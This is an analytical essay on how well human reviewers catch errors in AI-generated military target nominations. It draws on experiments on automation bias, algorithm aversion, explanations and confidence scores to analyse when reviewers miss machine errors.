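Both tasks can be scored with the measures used for target review if a final answer that differs from the machine's counts as a rejection. A person who ignored the machine and kept their first answer would reject its wrong identifications whenever that answer was right. The table compares this baseline with what people did after hearing the advice. The figures are estimates from published averages, and those for the cadets also assume that their practice scores carried over and that half the advice was wrong.

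| | Wrong identifications rejected | Correct identifications rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment: own answers | 72% | 28% | 1.2 | 0 |
| The same people after hearing the robot | 34% | 9% | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets: own answers | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| The same cadets after hearing the AI | 69% | 12% | 1.7 | +0.3 |

In the robot experiment, detection fell by more than half. Most of the drop came from a change in criterion, as people needed far more doubt before they would contradict the machine. Sensitivity changed much less, as expected, because random advice contains no information about the target and so can't improve anyone's ability to judge it. The small differences in d' in the table are within estimation error. Benk and Miller found a similar pattern with word puzzles.

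The criterion also suggests roughly how accurate people thought the machine was. If they cared equally about both kinds of mistake, participants in the robot experiment behaved as if the machine were right about 70 per cent of the time, and the cadets as if their AI were right about 64 per cent of the time. The exact numbers are unreliable because the calculation pools people who differed considerably. Still, it suggests that modest trust in a machine can be enough to make people miss most of its errors if their own evidence is weak.

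### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

Legal scholars often assume that people who review AI targets will defer to the machine so much that their own judgement adds little. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that these scholars seldom have evidence for this and tend to ignore research on algorithm aversion. He tested the assumption with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

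The three researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess target intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers measure whether participants approve the strike.

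Participants were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. The researchers also gave participants more information about the basis for the recommendation. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), this reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky writes that it eliminated the gap between the AI and human sources, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

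This experiment has the most relevant participants and the most realistic screen of all these experiments, but it is also the hardest to interpret as evidence about error detection. Measuring detection would have required nominations that were wrong and that a careful reviewer could recognise as wrong. A lower approval rate for AI-sourced strikes shows only that people were more willing to reject them. Suppose that reviewers approve 90 per cent of human-sourced nominations and 80 per cent of AI-sourced ones, but ignore the evidence in both cases. Out of 100 wrong nominations from each source, they would stop 10 from the humans and 20 from the machine, so they would appear averse to the algorithm but still miss 80 of its errors.

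"Aversion" may also be the wrong word, because participants were right to prefer the human officers if the officers really were more reliable than the machine. The finding that more information narrows the gap is also ambiguous. Details about sources help reviewers if they distinguish correct nominations from wrong ones, but if they only make every nomination look better supported, reviewers will approve more of the wrong ones too.

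Approval also depends on factors unrelated to whether the target is correct. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes in the study. A reviewer who wants revenge has a different threshold for approving a strike from one who doesn't, even if both read the evidence equally well.

### What officers say about trusting AI

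Surveys of American officers are consistent with the Israeli result, but they test error detection even less directly. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He varied nine features of each system, including its precision, its autonomy and how many civilians would die. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with average trust falling to 0.47 when deaths were highest.

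In his article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko says he surveyed a convenience sample of nearly 100 senior officers, as well as almost 500 students in the US officer training programme at civilian universities. The students were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This difference could matter because junior staff may well do much of the routine checking of nominations. But Lushenko did not test how his respondents would respond to a wrong identification, and people who say in a survey that they distrust AI may still accept its answer when they are tired and unsure.

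### Why the results differ

Findings of automation bias and algorithm aversion conflict partly because they are based on different comparisons. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, whereas *Black Box Warfare* compares trust in a machine with trust in human officers. A person can prefer human advice and still rely too much on the machine.

The aircraft experiments also included human advisers, which helps separate deference to AI from deference to advice in general. Both the cadets and the young civilians switched slightly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the full nine-country sample, people switched most often for a human analyst who had undergone extensive testing and training. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. So much of what researchers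 call automation bias in these tasks may be a general tendency to defer to advice. The robot experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether a person giving random answers would have been just as persuasive. The distinction affects the remedy, because teaching reviewers about the weaknesses of AI won't do much if they would defer to any adviser.

The gap in approval between human-sourced and AI-sourced nominations could be larger at high collateral damage because officers require more certainty when more civilians are at risk. This is a simpler explanation than the common idea in the literature that people become more suspicious of algorithms as a decision becomes more serious, which would also explain the gap. For example, if an officer thinks a human-sourced nomination is 90 per cent likely to be correct and a similar AI-sourced one 85 per cent, the officer may require 80 per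 cent when few civilians are at risk and approve both. When many are at risk, the officer may require 88 per cent and approve only the human-sourced one. The officer trusts the AI the same amount in both cases, but the small difference in trust between the two sources affects the decision only at the higher threshold.

Participants in the robot experiments showed a little of the same caution. Those who had first identified the target as civilian were somewhat less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified an enemy. The overall reversal rates of 58 and 67 per cent combine both kinds of disagreement, but a system that nominates targets only recommends attacks. The rates therefore probably overstate how often the same participants would have accepted a false identification of an enemy. Even so, most of them deferred to a guess despite the reminder about dead children.

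The difference between the cadets and the robot experiments probably has more to do with the quality of the reviewer's own evidence than with the stakes. In the easy aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide and see that the advice was wrong. In the robot task, they had to rely on their memory of a symbol that was no longer visible. Horowitz and Kahn found that harder rounds increased switching in response to AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and in the robot experiments the people who deferred to the robot were those who had been least sure. In target review, a bus labelled "missile launcher" is like the easy aircraft, because the reviewer can see the error. A name with a score beside it gives the reviewer less evidence than the robot task did, since those participants had at least seen the symbol briefly.

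Expertise helps partly in the same way, because an expert sees more in the same picture, but it can't help when the picture doesn't contain the answer. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice comes from rounds chosen because the right answer was visible, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle an outdated database entry or a phone that has changed hands. It is also unclear how experienced analysts would compare with the cadets, who are students. Analysts who have worked with a system for months have had time to form habits around it.

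Feedback is missing from most of this research, and in that respect the experiments are realistic. The aircraft participants learned how good they were in practice, but not how good the adviser was. The robot's participants learned neither. Real reviewers seldom find out whether they were right either. They do, however, work with the same system for much longer than ten or twelve trials, and they hear what colleagues think of it. A notorious failure could make them wary, and a long run without visible mistakes could make them complacent. (Research on automation in other fields has more to say about this.)

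Perhaps the most important difference from operations is that participants in the aircraft and robot experiments answered before the machine did, whereas a reviewer of target nominations sees the machine's answer first. This could make reviewers either more or less likely than participants to accept a wrong identification. Someone who has already decided that an aircraft is friendly must deliberately abandon that judgement to accept the machine's answer. A reviewer who sees "enemy" first may never form an independent judgement, and can accept the identification by doing nothing further. However, people may doubt themselves more when a machine contradicts an answer they have already given than when they only read a nomination.

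The first effect seems likely to be stronger, because the reviewer's own look at the evidence is the only independent check. If so, the rates from the answer-first experiments understate how often people accept a wrong nomination when the evidence is equally clear. None of these experiments compares the two orders directly, and none measures omission errors. Kahn and colleagues note that their participants could never correct an identification without first receiving advice, so the study can't show what people overlook when a system raises no alert.

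A closer test would show military reviewers a nomination first, with the kind of file they would see at work, and include some wrong nominations whose errors they could find in the file or another available source. *Black Box Warfare* already has the personnel and interface for this. Adding known errors to the same design could establish whether Israeli reviewers' reluctance to approve AI-sourced strikes helps them identify and reject strikes on the wrong targets or only leads them to reject more strikes overall.

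## What makes reviewers miss more of a machine's errors?

Civilian studies suggest that people miss more errors when they see the machine's answer first, a question the aircraft and robot experiments left open. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, most often from health care, with 19,774 participants. In one of them, by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. When Cabitza and colleagues tried both orders in medical diagnosis, showing the AI's suggestion first improved accuracy but also gave wrong suggestions more influence.

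The same reviewer with the same evidence can catch more or fewer errors depending on how an employer sets up the work. Other conditions also matter, including how often the machine is right.

### A machine that is nearly always right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The half with only the flight instruments did better.

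The report *Automation* helps explain how a very reliable aid could leave people worse off. It compares performance on identical events with and without an aid. When the aid worked correctly, students who had it did only modestly better than those who didn't, because they could already do most of the task from their instruments. When the aid failed to raise an alert, students who had it missed more events than those who didn't. An analyst who would never have found a particular warehouse among thousands of images gains much more from software, so the result doesn't mean that armed forces would do better without it.

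Neither comparison shows whether a more reliable aid leads to more missed errors than a less reliable one. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, comes closer. In a passage quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it reports that people consistently made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. However, varying accuracy also occasionally reminds people that the machine can fail, and these reminders may affect how many errors they miss as much as the machine's average accuracy does.

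A bad machine can mislead people just as easily if they don't know it is bad. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which 30 physicians read heart traces with the help of automated diagnoses, half of which were wrong. Wrong diagnoses cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from 85 to 42 per cent and that of the other physicians from 86 to 27 per cent. A machine's reliability can affect how carefully reviewers check its output only if it changes how reliable they think the machine is. Reviewers of targets seldom find out which nominations were wrong, so they may have to go by the system's reputation.

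### The reliability paradox

A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but each error is more likely to get past the reviewer. Whether the total number of passed errors falls depends on which change is larger. If *e* is the number of errors and *m* the share that the reviewer misses, the total falls when

e₂ × m₂ < e₁ × m₁

where 1 stands for the old machine and 2 for the new one. The reviewer in the earlier worked example passed 40 of the 100 errors in 1,000 nominations. If a new machine makes only 50 errors, fewer than 40 get through as long as the reviewer misses less than 80 per cent of them. If it makes fewer than 40, the total falls even if the reviewer approves everything.

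When a machine makes fewer errors, the best criterion requires stronger evidence to reject a nomination, so a reviewer who follows it misses a larger share of the errors. The table shows this effect for a reviewer who keeps a d' of 1.5, adjusts the criterion perfectly to each machine, and treats passing an error as about four times as bad as rejecting a correct nomination.

| Wrong nominations (of 1,000) | Share of them missed | Errors passed | Correct nominations rejected |
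|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 90 |
| 50 | 59% | 30 | 37 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 8 |

This reviewer shows no automation bias, yet misses twice as large a share of the best machine's errors as of the worst machine's. Both kinds of mistake become less common as the machine improves. A rising miss rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have become careless.

The table assumes, though, that the reviewer studies each file as carefully as before. If he trusts the machine that makes 50 errors so much that he stops opening the files, he will miss all 50, ten more than he missed with the machine that made 100. A moderate improvement in the machine can therefore let more errors through, but a very large one can't, because the machine then makes fewer errors than the reviewer used to miss.

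The errors that remain after a machine improves may also be harder to catch. In the earlier example of a shared database, the reviewer missed 60 of 100 errors, including all 50 that came from the database. Suppose engineers improve the image software until it makes none of the visible errors. The reviewer still misses all 50 database errors. The machine now makes half as many errors, but the number missed falls only from 60 to 50, and the detection rate drops from 40 per cent to zero even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

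Finally, a force may use a better machine to nominate more targets. If the machine in the second row of the table makes 3,000 nominations instead of 1,000, reviewers miss about 89 errors, more than twice as many as they miss with the worst machine at 1,000 nominations. The share of approved targets that are wrong is still lower, but the people living near the extra targets face a new risk.

### A recommendation or a description

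*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots dealt with an engine fire in a simulator. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots who used it did so, even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the recommendation. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

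The difference is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recommending an action. A traditional checklist can't detect a fire, so the pilots who used one had no machine diagnosis. A cleaner test would compare two wrong automated messages, "fire in engine 1" and "shut down engine 1".

Reviews of the wider literature do support the distinction. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, bias tends to increase when aids recommend specific actions instead of only supporting analysis. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a review of 74 studies by Goddard and colleagues, which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Among the ways to reduce the bias, the review lists presenting information instead of recommendations and making advice less prominent on the screen. Presenting only information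 probably helps because people still have to reach a conclusion themselves, and may notice as they do so that the evidence doesn't support it.

A target nomination is a recommendation. The software could instead report that six lorries visited a warehouse on three nights and that two of them had earlier been at an army depot. The analyst would have to decide what the pattern meant, and might consider that the warehouse belonged to a food wholesaler. This would take longer, and the software would still influence the analyst by selecting these facts from among thousands. Many descriptions also contain a judgement, so a reviewer who accepts the label "missile launcher" for a vehicle has little left to decide.

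Showing people alternatives is another way to leave more of the judgement to them, but it did little to help them find an AI model's mistakes in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). People saw the model's top two answers to 122 questions on which confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on the 76 that it had got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

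### The effort needed to check

Lyell, Magrabi, Coiera and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to each prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that would cause significant harm or seriously endanger the patient. In some cases the software correctly flagged that medicine. In others it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The remaining cases had no alerts, which shows how well the students did without help.

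| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine missed | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Safe medicine withheld | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. The students still withheld the safe medicine in nearly two thirds of the cases with a false alert, even though each alert gave direct access to the reference.

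A wrong target nomination is like a false alert in the prescribing experiment, since in both cases the machine flags something harmless. Romeo and Conti cite a 2024 study by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to notice targets that an AI had missed than to notice its false alarms. The raw results of the prescribing experiment were similar, with students failing to notice 78 per cent of the dangerous medicines and accepting 64 per cent of the false alerts. But the false alerts did more damage compared with what students do unaided, because students would have missed about half of the dangerous medicines without any software, whereas they seldom withheld a safe one without an alert.

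The same figures give a rough estimate of how reliable the software would have to be, assuming students reacted to alerts the same way however often it was right. It would reduce the number of dangerous medicines missed if it worked correctly in more than about 41 per cent of cases, but it would reduce the number of safe medicines withheld only if it did so in more than about 96 per cent. A machine can easily help people miss less of what they are looking for and still increase the number of false accusations they make.

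Reviewers probably also miss more errors when the machine's answers are harder to check. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, when it was complicated to verify that the automation was right. Researchers had previously thought the bias occurred only when people had several tasks at once. But the tasks compared also differ in many other ways, and Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a condition without automation.

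The prescribing experiment tested the idea more directly and didn't support it. Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of relevant information, while complex cases had eight medicines and 17 pieces. Both kinds of error were about as common in complex cases as in simple ones. However, students without alerts missed 46 per cent of the dangerous medicines in simple cases and 48 per cent in complex ones, so the additional information apparently didn't make the task much harder. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer who has to request a recording from another agency and have it translated.

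Rejecting an answer can also take effort, even after a reviewer finds that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work. US vetting creates the same incentive to accept an answer by requiring reasons only from agencies that disagree. A form that took as long to complete for agreement as for disagreement would remove that incentive without making reviewers more suspicious.

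Making a nomination easier to check helps only some of the people who follow a wrong answer. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person doesn't look at readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Putting a recent satellite image next to the nomination could help a reviewer with weak bias, but it won't help one who sees a playground in the image and concludes that the database must be right. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people accepted wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it.

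This is also why recording which files reviewers open isn't enough. Still, checking more thoroughly seems to help on average. In a study of personnel selection by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people who examined an AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Dashboards that condensed the data heavily led people to verify less, although their decisions did not get worse in that study.

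### Time pressure and competing tasks

In another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, Cao and colleagues separately limited the time people had before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. People stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time after seeing it, and trusted their own judgement more when they had more time beforehand. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted the AI better in spatial reasoning even when they had to hurry. An extra minute with the raw imagery before the nomination appears may therefore help a reviewer more than an extra minute at the end, but none of the studies in this group tested this with targets.

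Lyell and colleagues interrupted some students in the middle of a case to make them calculate a dose, but this did not significantly change either kind of error. A single short interruption is much milder than an hour in an operations room, where a reviewer may follow several radio channels while reading a file. Romeo and Conti also describe an experiment by Sato and colleagues with a warning system that was right 70 per cent of the time. People trusted it more in a high-risk version of the task, regardless of its reliability and particularly when they had a lot to do. They still divided their attention effectively, so the extra trust did not come from neglecting to watch the system.

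Even attentive reviewers miss more errors when nominations arrive faster than they can check them. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a file properly, and a reviewer who does so catches 80 per cent of errors. He can check 12 files in an hour. If 20 nominations arrive in that hour and he approves the other eight unread, he catches about 48 per cent of the errors. If 40 arrive, he catches about 24 per cent. These figures assume that he chooses the 12 at random. A reviewer who can tell which nominations look doubtful will catch more errors, at least of the kind that make a nomination look doubtful.

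Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias, because the person never had a fair chance to consult the evidence. The distinction matters because a course on the weaknesses of AI might help a reviewer who has five minutes to check a nomination but spends only one, while a reviewer who has only 30 seconds needs more colleagues or fewer nominations.

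### After the machine has failed

People usually trust a machine less after seeing it fail, and the timing of the failure matters. Nourani and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti describe, showed some people cases that an AI system handled well first and showed others cases that it handled badly first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Experts adjusted their trust over time, while novices showed more automation bias.

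The underestimate suggests that some people who began with the failures became more willing to reject the system's answers, including correct ones. Jovchevski and colleagues mention research on algorithm aversion that suggests the same thing. In it, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it clearly outperformed human judgement. A force that begins training with the machine's worst mistakes should therefore also measure false rejections afterwards.

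Telling people that a system can be wrong has had mixed results. In the personnel study by Kupfer and colleagues, people who knew about possible AI errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. In a mammography study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, positive or negative information about the AI did not significantly affect radiologists' decisions. The medical students had also received a warning. Reviewers can't tell from a general warning which alert is false. A more specific warning, such as that the software confuses buses with launchers, helps them know what to look for in an image of a bus, but doesn't help them spot errors caused by outdated databases.

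Trust can also carry over from one system to another. Duan et al., cited by Romeo and Conti, found that people apply what they have learned about one AI system to the next, although they don't usually assume that one human colleague is reliable because another was. An analyst who has spent a year with good image software might therefore trust a new program that scores people from phone records, even though scoring people this way is much harder.

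Long experience of the work itself gives better but incomplete protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were good, so a supervisor who saw only those cases would hardly have noticed the difference. Experience did not help with abnormalities that the AI had overlooked. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

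### Explanations

Designers often propose that systems explain their output so people can judge whether to believe it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people received written explanations with an AI's advice. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share who followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When it was wrong, 40.0 per cent correctly overrode it without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

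Overall, people with explanations used the advice slightly better, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The figures imply that about three quarters of the advice was right, so people would do better simply by agreeing with it more often. If correct overrides count as detections, d' was 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, a difference that could also be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If the machine had been wrong more often, the same explanations could have led to fewer good decisions.

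*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites three studies from 2021 to 2025 that also found explanations made people agree with an AI more, whether or not it was right. Among the mammography readers, heat maps that highlighted the areas behind the AI's suggestion improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the heat maps tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A box around a vehicle in a satellite image could similarly lead a target reviewer to study the vehicle closely and overlook the market stalls beside it.

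Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make people more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate. Long explanations can overload people, but in one study people were most vulnerable to wrong recommendations when explanations were very simple. The reduced aversion to AI reported in *Black Box Warfare* may also reflect greater acceptance rather than better error detection.

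Some kinds of explanation do help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) discusses a large experiment with answers from language models, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer cited its sources or the explanation visibly contradicted itself. A source gives readers something to check, and a contradiction shows that something is wrong even to readers who don't know the subject. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they don't help anyone verify the answer.

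For a building, a useful explanation might give the date of the latest image, the source of the label "barracks" and the date an analyst last confirmed it. A reviewer who saw that the confirmation was ten years old would know what to ask for next. A longer, fluent paragraph about the site's military importance might well persuade more reviewers, whether or not the building was still a barracks.

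## Do confidence scores help reviewers or anchor them?

Many systems give each answer a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Scores are quick to read, so they appeal to reviewers who are short of time. They can help reviewers focus on the weakest nominations, but they can also anchor a reviewer's judgement before he opens the file.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

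A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Nine in ten of the nominations it scores 0.9 should be correct, and six in ten of those it scores 0.6. Software that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every nomination 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone choose which file to open. Face-recognition software often reports how similar two images are rather than a probability, so a score of 98 out of 100 doesn't mean a 98 per cent chance that they show the same person.

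Calibration also depends on where a force uses the software. Suppose engineers test a vehicle detector on images in which half the vehicles are missile launchers, and nine in ten of the vehicles that score 0.9 are launchers. That score is then nine times as common among launchers as among other vehicles. If the force moves the detector to a district where only one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, 19 other vehicles will score 0.9 for every nine launchers that do. The screen still shows 0.9 and the software recognises launchers as well as before, but only about 32 per cent of the vehicles with that score are launchers.

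A change of sensor can do more damage, because it can also make the software less accurate. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle, then several missiles using a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but its confidence score stayed at 90 per cent. A reviewer who trusted that score would have expected 10 errors in every 100 identifications, when there would have been about 75.

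Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery but little from other angles, and foreign missiles are much harder to photograph than the pedestrians and street lights that self-driving cars learn from. The test is limited evidence, since Defense One doesn't report the number of images or the spread of the scores. But it does show why a score can't be relied on to reveal that conditions have changed, because the software calculates the score with the same model that has stopped working.

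The best-known accuracy figures for the Pentagon's Maven system come from 2024 reports that it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its accuracy reportedly fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Much of its training data came from deserts. The reports don't establish whether Maven's confidence fell along with its accuracy, which matters more to a reviewer than its average accuracy. If a system was right 30 per cent of the time in snow and scored those answers at 0.3, reviewers could see from the scores that the answers were likely to be wrong.

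The 2024 figures are old, but newer ones are hard to find. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026, reports that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. That assessment was about productivity, and found that about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS gives no new figure for how often the labels are right. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 per cent a week into the first combat trials, when the software was sorting drone video into people, vehicles and types of building. The 2024 figure is lower, but the tests were different, so the two don't establish a trend.

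According to CSIS, Maven displays a yellow box around a potential target in live video, and analysts confirm or correct the software's label. CSIS does not mention a confidence score. If reviewers see only the box, the display does not show them how uncertain the software's answer is.

### Using scores to choose what to check

Scores are most useful when a reviewer can't check everything. Suppose a calibrated system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. It scores 500 nominations at 0.98, and 10 of these are wrong. It scores 300 at 0.90, with 30 wrong, and 200 at 0.70, with 60 wrong. A reviewer has time to check 200 files properly and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them. If he picks the files at random, they contain 20 errors on average and he catches 16. If he picks the 200 with the lowest scores, they contain 60 errors and he catches 48.

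Checking the lowest-scored nominations first works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as they rank the nominations in roughly the right order. It fails for errors that don't lower the score. A school that the database lists as a barracks may well get a high score, and a reviewer who starts at the bottom of the list will reach it last, if at all.

The most encouraging evidence comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence and how it had changed over time, according to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association. These pilots had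 significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

This study is more relevant than most because the pilots were professionals doing a dangerous task under time pressure. But they could tell that their response was wrong if the aircraft kept icing up, whereas a target reviewer who approves the wrong warehouse sees nothing change on the screen. Pilots with the updated display were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, so part of the display's benefit may have come from combining a falling score with this feedback.

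The comparison in that experiment was with overall reliability, a poor guide to single cases. *Supporting Trust Calibration* suggests that pilots need more than this figure, and later work supports this. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deception, in which the machine was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone 51 per cent. Telling people about the machine's accuracy made them accept its answers more often, whether or not the answers were correct. The West Point cadets responded in much the same way to a system described as extensively tested.

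Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. They answered alone, then saw its prediction, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially when they saw the prediction, but only to 49.8 per cent, and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence in their own answer cut the odds of switching by about 42 per cent. The sample was small (the reported statistics imply about 27 people), but the result suggests that reviewers given a general accuracy figure use their own certainty to decide which cases it applies to.

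Zhang and colleagues tested scores for individual cases more directly. They asked 72 people online to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and a model's. Half also read a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The model was well calibrated, and the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50 and 100 per cent.

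Showing the scores changed how people used the model but did not make their final predictions more accurate. Without the scores, participants followed the model about equally often whatever its confidence. When they saw the scores, they followed it much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, and there was little difference below that.

Participants alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. The model was more accurate than participants as a group at every level of machine confidence, even where it was only slightly better than a coin toss, because the cases it found hard were also hard for people. Always accepting the model's answer would have been right 75 per cent of the time, and a confidence score can't improve on that unless people have information about the doubtful cases that the model lacks.

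Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants knowledge the model lacked by showing them marital status and, in some conditions, hiding it from the model. This made no significant difference to how participants used the model or to the benefit of the scores. But in earlier tests, removing marital status had only reduced the model's accuracy from 84 to 83 per cent, so knowing it gave participants very little advantage. A reviewer with a recent voice recording that the software never processed would have a much bigger advantage.

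Participants guessed incomes for a few cents and learned after every case who had been right, so their task was very different from approving a strike. The same reasoning still applies to target review. A reviewer who responds to a low score by rechecking the same blurred image that produced it will spend longer on the file but may not catch more errors.

### Does the number pull the reviewer's judgement?

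Researchers can measure anchoring by assigning scores at random, so that any effect must come from the number itself. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a surveillance image of a robber beside three candidates that face-recognition software had supposedly found. All three were lookalikes and presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned them scores of 98, 90 and 84.

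| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The score changed how similar participants thought the faces were, but not whom they picked. About three quarters of participants identified one of the innocent men as the robber, and their choices were split almost evenly among the men. With only 110 choices, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have paid little attention to the scores, since 128 of the 149 made at least two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

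Biographical details had more influence than the scores. In a second task with different faces, participants read that one candidate had committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time and a third had served in the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka had assigned these details at random, yet 51.2 per cent of the wrong identifications were of the supposed repeat offender. They caution that the faces in this task were also of a different race, which could explain part of the difference. In a target file, a line such as "cousin of a known commander" might well influence a reviewer more than the difference between scores of 0.90 and 0.98.

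Experts working on real cases also seem to pay less attention to an item's score than to its rank on the list. Fingerprint software searches a database and ranks the closest prints, with the true match, if there is one, usually at the top. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) put altered lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. The study, which Dror and colleagues also published as an article in 2012, used 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each. They moved the matching print to the top of some lists and nearer the bottom of others.

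The matching print's position in the list affected how often the examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Their false identifications tended to come from the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. Position mattered most when they spent little time on a comparison. The score displayed with the matching print had no effect.

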